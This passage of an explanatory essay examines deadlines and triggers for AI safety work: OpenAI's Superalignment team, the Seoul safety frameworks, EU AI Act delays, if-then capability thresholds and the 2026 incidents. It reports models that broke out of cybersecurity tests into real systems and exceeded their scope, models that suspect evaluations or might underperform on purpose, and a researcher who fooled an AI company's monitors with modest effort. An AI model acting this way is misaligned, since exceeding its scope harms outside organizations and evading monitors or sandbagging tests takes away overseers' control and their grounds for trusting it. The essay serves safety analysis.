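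The objection about motives is more serious. A bank lost no customers by finishing its Y2K repairs early, but an AI developer that delays a model for safety work may lose business to one that does not, because the abilities that make its systems dangerous are also the ones it sells. The lack of a known repair matters most for setting a deadline, because managers cannot schedule backwards from a date without knowing the steps.

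An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws a different lesson from Y2K, a problem caused by a dull technical choice. It raises the question of which harmless-looking standards adopted now could cause trouble in thirty years, and the concern that talk of extinction distracts from them. This is a good question about how companies are building AI into other systems, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the more dramatic danger is a few years away.

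Some AI safety work has known steps. A company knows how to hire an auditor, write a plan or restrict which computers an AI system can reach, and it can do these things by a set date, much as owners of old programs could widen their date fields. OpenAI set a date for a harder task, solving the research problem itself.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team aimed to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, by mid-2027.

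The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that they could trust it, and then use it to help align more capable systems. OpenAI said that to succeed, the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem. This test is much vaguer than setting a computer's clock forward, but it let outsiders help judge the result.

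OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. OpenAI kept acquiring more, so the promise amounted to less than 20 percent of its total. If it had secured, say, 10,000 chips by July 2023 and had 100,000 by 2027, the promised 2,000 chips would be only 2 percent of its 2027 total. Leike's description left it unclear whether the computing power was for the team or for any work at OpenAI on aligning superintelligence.

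Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this allocation. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Internal conflict may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

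This does not show whether four years would have been enough, because the team had less than one. Other teams at OpenAI continued to work on alignment, but the date did not protect this team's resources. Federal agencies repairing Y2K systems had to answer to Congress and OMB, whereas OpenAI made the promise and decided for itself whether to keep it. It had also published no interim targets that would have shown outsiders it was falling behind.

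The team's experience resembles Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, in which players who were very unsure of the required amount mostly gave less than they had pledged. A company can sincerely promise resources for a problem of unknown size and still decide each quarter that a product should get them first.

### Safety frameworks due in February 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a more modest promise from 16 AI companies, that each would publish a safety framework explaining how the company would assess and manage severe risks from its models. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France, which opened on February 10, 2025.

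In November 2024, the UK government held a conference in San Francisco where developers could discuss their frameworks and how to carry out the commitments. By February 7, 2025, it had added more companies to the list of signatories, for a total of 20.

In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

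Ten of the 12 frameworks came from the original 16 signatories, so at most ten of those companies met the deadline. One of the ten, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft by then. It gave itself three months to finish the document and took about six.

The deadline probably hurried some companies, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitment could have prompted at most seven of the original signatories' ten frameworks.

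Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfill the commitments. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the frameworks against the details of what the companies had promised. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), it reported that most of the 16 companies had fallen short on at least one part. It named Meta and xAI, which had each published a document, as well as Mistral, which had published nothing.

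METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a clearer idea of what the documents contained by December 2025. It checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
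| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to find a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements. Companies most often left out the elements that could cost them money, such as conditions for halting development. Every company included a process for changing its own rules.

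Many of the documents also have little to do with alignment. According to METR's summary, only three of the 12, those from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control among the dangers they cover. Several others cover AI that automates AI research, which is related, but Meta's and G42's are about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Meta's also includes chemical weapons. A company could therefore meet the deadline and keep its promise as written without addressing whether its own systems would do what it intended.

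Companies that published nothing faced no penalty. Inflection AI had no framework in METR's list, even though its co-founder Reid Hoffman had called the commitments "a crucial step forward" in a statement the UK government published. Inflection's lapse is forgivable, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff shortly before the summit and Inflection was no longer competing to build the most capable models. That excuse does not apply to Mistral, which was still competing. California has since gone further by passing a law that requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

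### The European Union's moving dates

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law whose provisions take effect on set dates over several years. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

The bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, although the EU could not fine the makers of those models for another year. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, six days earlier.

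| Rules | Original date | Date in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The duties for high-risk systems depend on technical standards that explain how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission moved it to August, and they missed that too. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished.

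In the amendment, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the late creation of national enforcement authorities. Keeping the date would have forced companies to spend money complying with requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. But postponing it put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they had spent the money early while less careful competitors gained 16 months.

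The duties for general-purpose models could start on time because they did not depend on such standards being ready. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models. It instead referred companies to a code of practice, which was about two months late.

The Commission's first proposal, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to November 19, 2025, made the new dates for high-risk systems depend on when the standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to stop planning for several scenarios and work towards the final dates. Being able to plan for one set of dates is a benefit that American companies did not get from the SEC's conditional plan for international accounting standards. But a fixed date cannot make a standards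 committee agree, and if the remaining standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time. On this view, the problem lies in the rules themselves, and companies will find them as hard to follow in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. The delay may help more than Raposo allows, because finished standards would at least make the rules clearer.

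A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore rush a product onto the market before the date to avoid the requirements. By contrast, the NSA's deadline for quantum-safe encryption applies to new purchases, even of products already on sale.

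### The White House Accord

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence," the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

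The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies accepted at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

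Unlike most of the Seoul frameworks, the accord mentions alignment directly. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. This goal is narrower than making AI reliably pursue what people intend, but it identifies a specific failure that a company could look for.

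The dates require little of the companies. A company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The roadmap is a promise to announce further dates. Each company's minimum standards are internal, so they could differ widely, and a company could meet the date with weak ones. The companies accepted the first dates only four weeks before they had to meet them, which suggests that they expected no difficulty.

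An easy first deadline can still be useful, as the first cuts in the Montreal Protocol were, but those cuts were binding and came with regular reviews. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the industry accord binding. However, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking at the launch, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

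### Documents and research results

AI companies have also set dates for making their systems more capable. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, while admitting that the company might "totally fail." In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

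| Who set the date | Date | What was due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | February 2025 | Safety frameworks | At most 10 of the original 16 on time |
| European Commission | April, then August 2025 | Technical standards | Both dates missed, one standard published |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated research intern | Met, according to OpenAI |
| White House and six companies | December 2026 | Safety teams, auditors and roadmaps | Not yet due |
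| White House and six companies | January 2027 | Minimum internal standards | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | Mid-2027 | Alignment of superintelligence | Team dissolved in 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2027 | Reliable detection of most problems inside models | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Not yet due |

Most dates set for AI safety work are for documents, staff and audits. Companies have met some of these, while the best-known date for solving alignment was dropped after ten months. One explanation is that solving alignment depends on discoveries, which a manager can't order the way they can order a document, knowing when it is finished. This pattern rests on few cases, and several don't fit it.

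The European standards were late twice, although they are documents. Their writers had to agree on how to measure properties such as the accuracy and robustness of AI systems, which is partly a research question. A company writing a safety framework could avoid the difficult parts, as some did by omitting the conditions for halting development. Documents therefore seem easy to finish on time mainly when their writers can choose how much to include.

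OpenAI's research intern is a counterexample from capability research. It was a research goal with a date, and OpenAI reports meeting it. OpenAI also decided what counted as an intern, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. Still, developers can measure whether an AI completes more research tasks than it did six months earlier, and they can sell the result. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how much of the problem they have solved, and a safer model may earn its developer little extra. Capability research has both a better measure and far more money, so its success doesn't show which of the two alignment research needs more.

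Older research programs with target dates also had mixed results. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the decade ended, and NASA did it in July 1969. That December, newspaper advertisements urged President Nixon to conquer cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Congress expanded cancer research in 1971, but 1976 passed without a general cure. Both programs had a date and a great deal of money, but the Moon engineers understood the physics and could test each stage of the rocket, while cancer turned out to be many diseases whose biology scientists barely understood. People who expect enough engineering to solve alignment think it is closer to the Moon landing, and those who think the basic ideas are missing think it is closer to cancer.

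In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a target of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability means working out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. The target is narrower than solving alignment, and researchers can partly test whether they have met it by planting a fault in a model and asking a separate team to find it. It is harder to tell what share of all problems they would detect, because they don't know about the ones they have missed.

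The capability and alignment dates may also depend on each other. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to use an automated researcher to do alignment work, and OpenAI now hopes to have one by March 2028, less than a year after the team's original deadline. If it arrives on schedule, OpenAI could use it for alignment too. Somebody would first have to establish that it was doing the research honestly, and Anthropic's interpretability target is the closest thing in the table to a date by which that could be checked.

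## Capability thresholds, release checks and accidents as triggers for AI safety work

Most dates set for AI safety work are for documents and audits, because nobody can schedule a discovery. With a trigger, the agreed action is due whenever a specified condition occurs, so no date is needed. AI companies mostly use test results and their own product launches as triggers. Accidents also set off a good deal of safety work in 2026, usually without any response agreed beforehand.

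### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for such triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model reaches a stated ability must have stated safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who doubts it will ever exist can accept the same commitment, because the doubter expects it to require very little.

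To set a capability threshold, a developer first defines an ability precisely enough to test. OpenAI, for example, calls its highest level of hacking ability Critical. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

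The developer then tests for the ability at set intervals. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). It also left a safety margin by setting the warning threshold well below the dangerous level of ability.

The margin has to be wider than the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and is tested each time its effective compute grows fourfold. A sixfold margin, the size Anthropic aimed for, puts the alarm at 10 units. At worst, the model passes a test at 9.9 units and is next tested at 39.6, when it is past the alarm but not yet dangerous. A threefold margin would put the alarm at 20 units. The model could then pass a test at 19.9 and become dangerous well before the next one,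 at 79.6.

Building the safeguards takes time too. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year and the safeguards take six months to build, compute grows by another factor of about 3.2 in that time, so the margin has to be at least 4 × 3.2, or about 13. A developer whose models improve quickly therefore needs more frequent tests, or safeguards that are ready before the alarm.

The last parts of the commitment are the safeguards and what the developer will stop if they are missing, which might be the release, all use inside the company, or further training. For safeguards that engineers know how to build, such as better security, stopping means a delay. If the missing safeguard is a research result, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is scheming, no margin is certain to be wide enough. The developer has then promised to stop for as long as the research takes, which could be years.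 That promise is the hardest for a company to keep and the most important for alignment.

### Astra

OpenAI acted on one of these thresholds in August 2026. After a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. All its earlier models had been a level lower. OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and tightened security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It monitored every run in which Astra acted as an agent and paused work that did not meet these controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying Astra's wider release.

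On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. Because OpenAI had agreed to act when it could not rule the ability out, the controls were in place 25 days before it reached this conclusion. A rule that required proof would have left Astra under the old controls for most of August. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public.

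The trigger concerned hacking rather than alignment, which is typical. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky helped write, acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly against human misuse. Isolation and monitoring limit the damage a misaligned model can do, but they don't make it better aligned.

### What the companies have changed in their rules

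The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can change them. Since the start of 2025, all three leading American developers have tightened some of their rules and loosened others.

| Company | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports that also cover unreleased models | No commitment to slow or stop by itself if it cannot show that the risk is low |
| OpenAI | Constant monitoring while training its most capable models | Can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
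| Google DeepMind | A threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some large internal uses | Warns that its safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

Anthropic's change is the most disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and that it can raise industry standards far more effectively if its own models are among the best.

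Whether Amodei is right depends on what happens when one company stops alone, and no company has stopped for long enough to find out. If its rivals carry on and are less careful, stopping removes one source of danger but may give them more influence. If they are looking for a sign that some company will actually stop, stopping could have a large effect.

The clauses about rivals resemble a promise to contribute as long as everyone else does. Such a promise works well in Barrett's coordination games when all the players keep it, but a single careless release would allow OpenAI to relax, which could then justify another company in relaxing too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments have too few ways to coordinate when prevention fails. Mengesha approves of companies stating openly how they will react to rivals, as Anthropic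 does in its version of the clause, but notes that Anthropic's stated reaction is to relax.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Some changes are reasonable, since a badly chosen threshold is useless. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will have difficulty convincing outsiders that its reasons were good.

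### Release checks

A release check is safety work that a developer must finish before deploying a model, so every launch becomes a deadline. The safety team can schedule backwards from the planned launch date, as Y2K managers did from January 2000. An unfinished check automatically blocks the launch and its sales, which gives product managers a reason to help. Developers release new models every few months, so the deadline recurs.

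Unlike the Y2K deadline, a launch date is set by the company, which can launch sooner by shortening the tests. When a rival is about to release something better, the company loses customers with each week of testing. Safeguards that continue after the tests also cost money. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent extra computing power, so a company that adopts it needs about 120 chips for work that a rival without monitoring can do with 100.

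Evidence on how companies handle this pressure is mixed. OpenAI held back Astra, and Amodei counts a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model among the company's sacrifices for safety. Yet Calvin's list also quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place," which is the usual argument for not falling behind. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

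A release check also comes too late for anything that goes wrong before release. Developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months, and Anthropic's August report covers a model it had not released. If the main danger is an AI that sabotages safety research or escapes from the company's computers, that danger depends little on the launch date.

OpenAI now sets safeguards for each stage of a model's development, from isolated environments during research, through alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, to protection against misuse after release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). METR favors a bigger change. In its June progress report (METR, 2026), it found regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checking a single model when it goes on sale. These assessments would cover internal models, but no launch would wait for the result,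 so the deadline would have to come from a fixed calendar, like the ozone treaty's reviews every four years.

### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

A trigger works only if people can tell that the condition has occurred. Early in 2026, METR estimated that a new model could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at 24 hours, it could have used this result to argue either that the safeguards were due or that they weren't. The company interpreting the result would also be the one paying for the safeguards. As in Barrett's game, a wide range lets people hope that the expensive step will prove unnecessary.

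Lowering the alarm threshold catches more dangerous models but also produces more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tested models are dangerous, and the test flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will catch 40 dangerous models, miss 10, and raise 95 false alarms, so about 70 percent of its alarms will be false. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while misses let harm build up unnoticed.

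METR's reviews of Anthropic show how hard the judgment is in practice. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low in its August report, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the new rating was probably right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

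A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves. A trigger for safety work may not go off when this happens if it is based on methods that might miss a higher risk.

METR then examined the risk from AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate AI research were no longer informative, because the models' scores were close to the maximum. Almost four months after July 15, neither Anthropic nor its best-informed outside reviewers could be sure whether the models had crossed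 the threshold.

Checking whether the promised safeguards work is also difficult. The August report disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have flagged the researcher's notes almost immediately if they had been watching those too.

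Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The last objection is hard to answer. But METR did publish unwelcome findings, and the terms of its reviews have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. For the November review, it could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

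### Models that suspect a test

Y2K owners could trust their clock tests partly because a payroll program could not recognize a test, whereas advanced AI models often do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

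This makes good behavior weaker evidence, but it doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results were wrong, because a model that wonders whether it is in a test does not necessarily behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases where it suspects a test and 10 percent of cases where it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, the measured rate is about 1.4 percent. In ordinary use, where the model may have much less reason for suspicion, the true rate could be several times higher. The 4 percent of cases without suspicion are the most useful, but there may be too few of them to measure rare behavior.

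A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. A model that wanted to avoid stricter controls could do badly on purpose, and the test would not trigger them. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warned that awareness of testing might weaken Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

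### The accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that several AI models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and into real computer systems. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's models. In exercises built by an outside company, Claude had to attack a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it, and in four cases it gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

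In these cases, Claude did harm partly because it had been told it was in a test. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well because it suspects one. A company that teaches its models to ignore suspicions that they are being tested could make this kind of accident more likely.

On August 4, AISI reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise in finding a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test. Meta also had an incident.

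All the cases described here happened during tests, too early for a release check to have prevented them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on a model's estimated ability will be missing when the estimate is too low.

Once the accidents were known, they changed what organizations did within weeks:

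| Organization | Change | Link to the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests | Close, since the access made its own incident possible |
| OpenAI | Constant monitoring when training its most capable models, with alerts within 30 minutes | Named as a reason, together with Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and began rewriting its framework | The same two reasons |
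| Anthropic | Changed its security and alignment practices and agreed to a review by METR | Direct, by its own account |

The two reasons OpenAI gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* are hard to separate because Astra reached its threshold within weeks of the breach. The White House Accord followed in late September and covers the same kind of failure, but the timing alone does not prove the accidents led to it.

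Anthropic's response is the clearest evidence that accidents prompt people to act in a way that reports do not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults before July in the documents it publishes with new models, but it made the changes only after it learned that its models had entered real systems.

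### Crises as a source of political will

Some people expect governments to behave in the same way. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible now. The United States and China each want an advantage, companies have far more money and expertise than regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The Chernobyl disaster led to international agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks.

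The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and opponents regroup, so what governments can achieve depends largely on what they have prepared. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties now, including limits that no AI system may cross, and giving public safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. They also want governments to define in advance which conditions would activate those powers.

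Their evidence comes from three main case studies, the financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry computer attack and COVID-19, chosen for their global impact and the different responses to them. Cases chosen this way can help explain why some responses went better than others, but they cannot show how often a crisis leads to useful rules. Ozone fits the argument well because governments already had a framework convention to build on when scientists reported the ozone hole. The American railroads are a warning that, after a crisis, the engineering can take much longer than the law. Congress ordered automatic braking a month after the Chatsworth crash, but the railroads needed twelve years to install it.

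People also have to agree on how to interpret an accident. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and in its own September assessment it judged the behavior misaligned. The interpretation determines whether the remedy is a better-configured test or better alignment. The same confusion after a serious accident could use up much of the time in which governments were willing to act.

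### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Mengesha proposes settling such questions early through a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but does not improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would practice the plans together. The contingency plans that federal agencies filed for Y2K were somewhat similar.

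Participants in the registry would not need to agree on how likely any scenario is. Two companies that disagree about the chance of an escape can still tell each other whom they would call and what they would shut down. Other fields have parts of such a system. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, and international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

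Companies have reasons to resist publishing a trigger. Doing so limits their freedom to decide case by case, shows what they would give up under pressure, and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. They would also pay most of the cost of staying ready to act, while everyone shared the benefit.

Mengesha relies partly on Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but describes them too broadly, as showing that cooperation collapses when either a threshold or its consequences are uncertain. Only uncertainty about the threshold had that effect. Players saw every pledge, but most still broke their own when the range of possible thresholds was widest, so a registry of promises would probably also fail if keeping them were expensive. Mengesha's suggestion that participants post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs, is therefore more important than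 filing the promises.

Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that the scenarios might be the wrong ones. A plan for a stolen model would not have helped much with a misconfigured test. But a list of whom to notify and who can shut a system down is useful in most emergencies.

### When the first serious accident comes too late

The main objection to relying on accidents is that the first serious one may be impossible to recover from. Fix on failure was tolerable for much of Y2K because an office could repair a program after it printed the wrong date. If an AI system had copied itself widely or helped somebody release an engineered virus, nobody might be able to repair anything afterward.

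The strength of the objection depends on whether small accidents come before large ones. The events of 2026 suggest that they sometimes do, because reckless models were caught while their abilities were still limited. But Anthropic admits in its August report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and a scheming model would have a reason to avoid small accidents that would expose it.

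A small accident can prompt safety work only if somebody notices it. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which prompted no response until Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Agreeing on a response in advance can improve the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the first serious accident is survivable, and that afterwards the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent a year until new safeguards are in place. If governments start from nothing and need three years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9³, or about 66 percent. If they have already agreed on the response and need only six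 months, it is about 85 percent. No response plan can raise it above 90 percent, because in the remaining cases the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Only safeguards already in place can help in those cases, so work on them has to be triggered before anything goes wrong.
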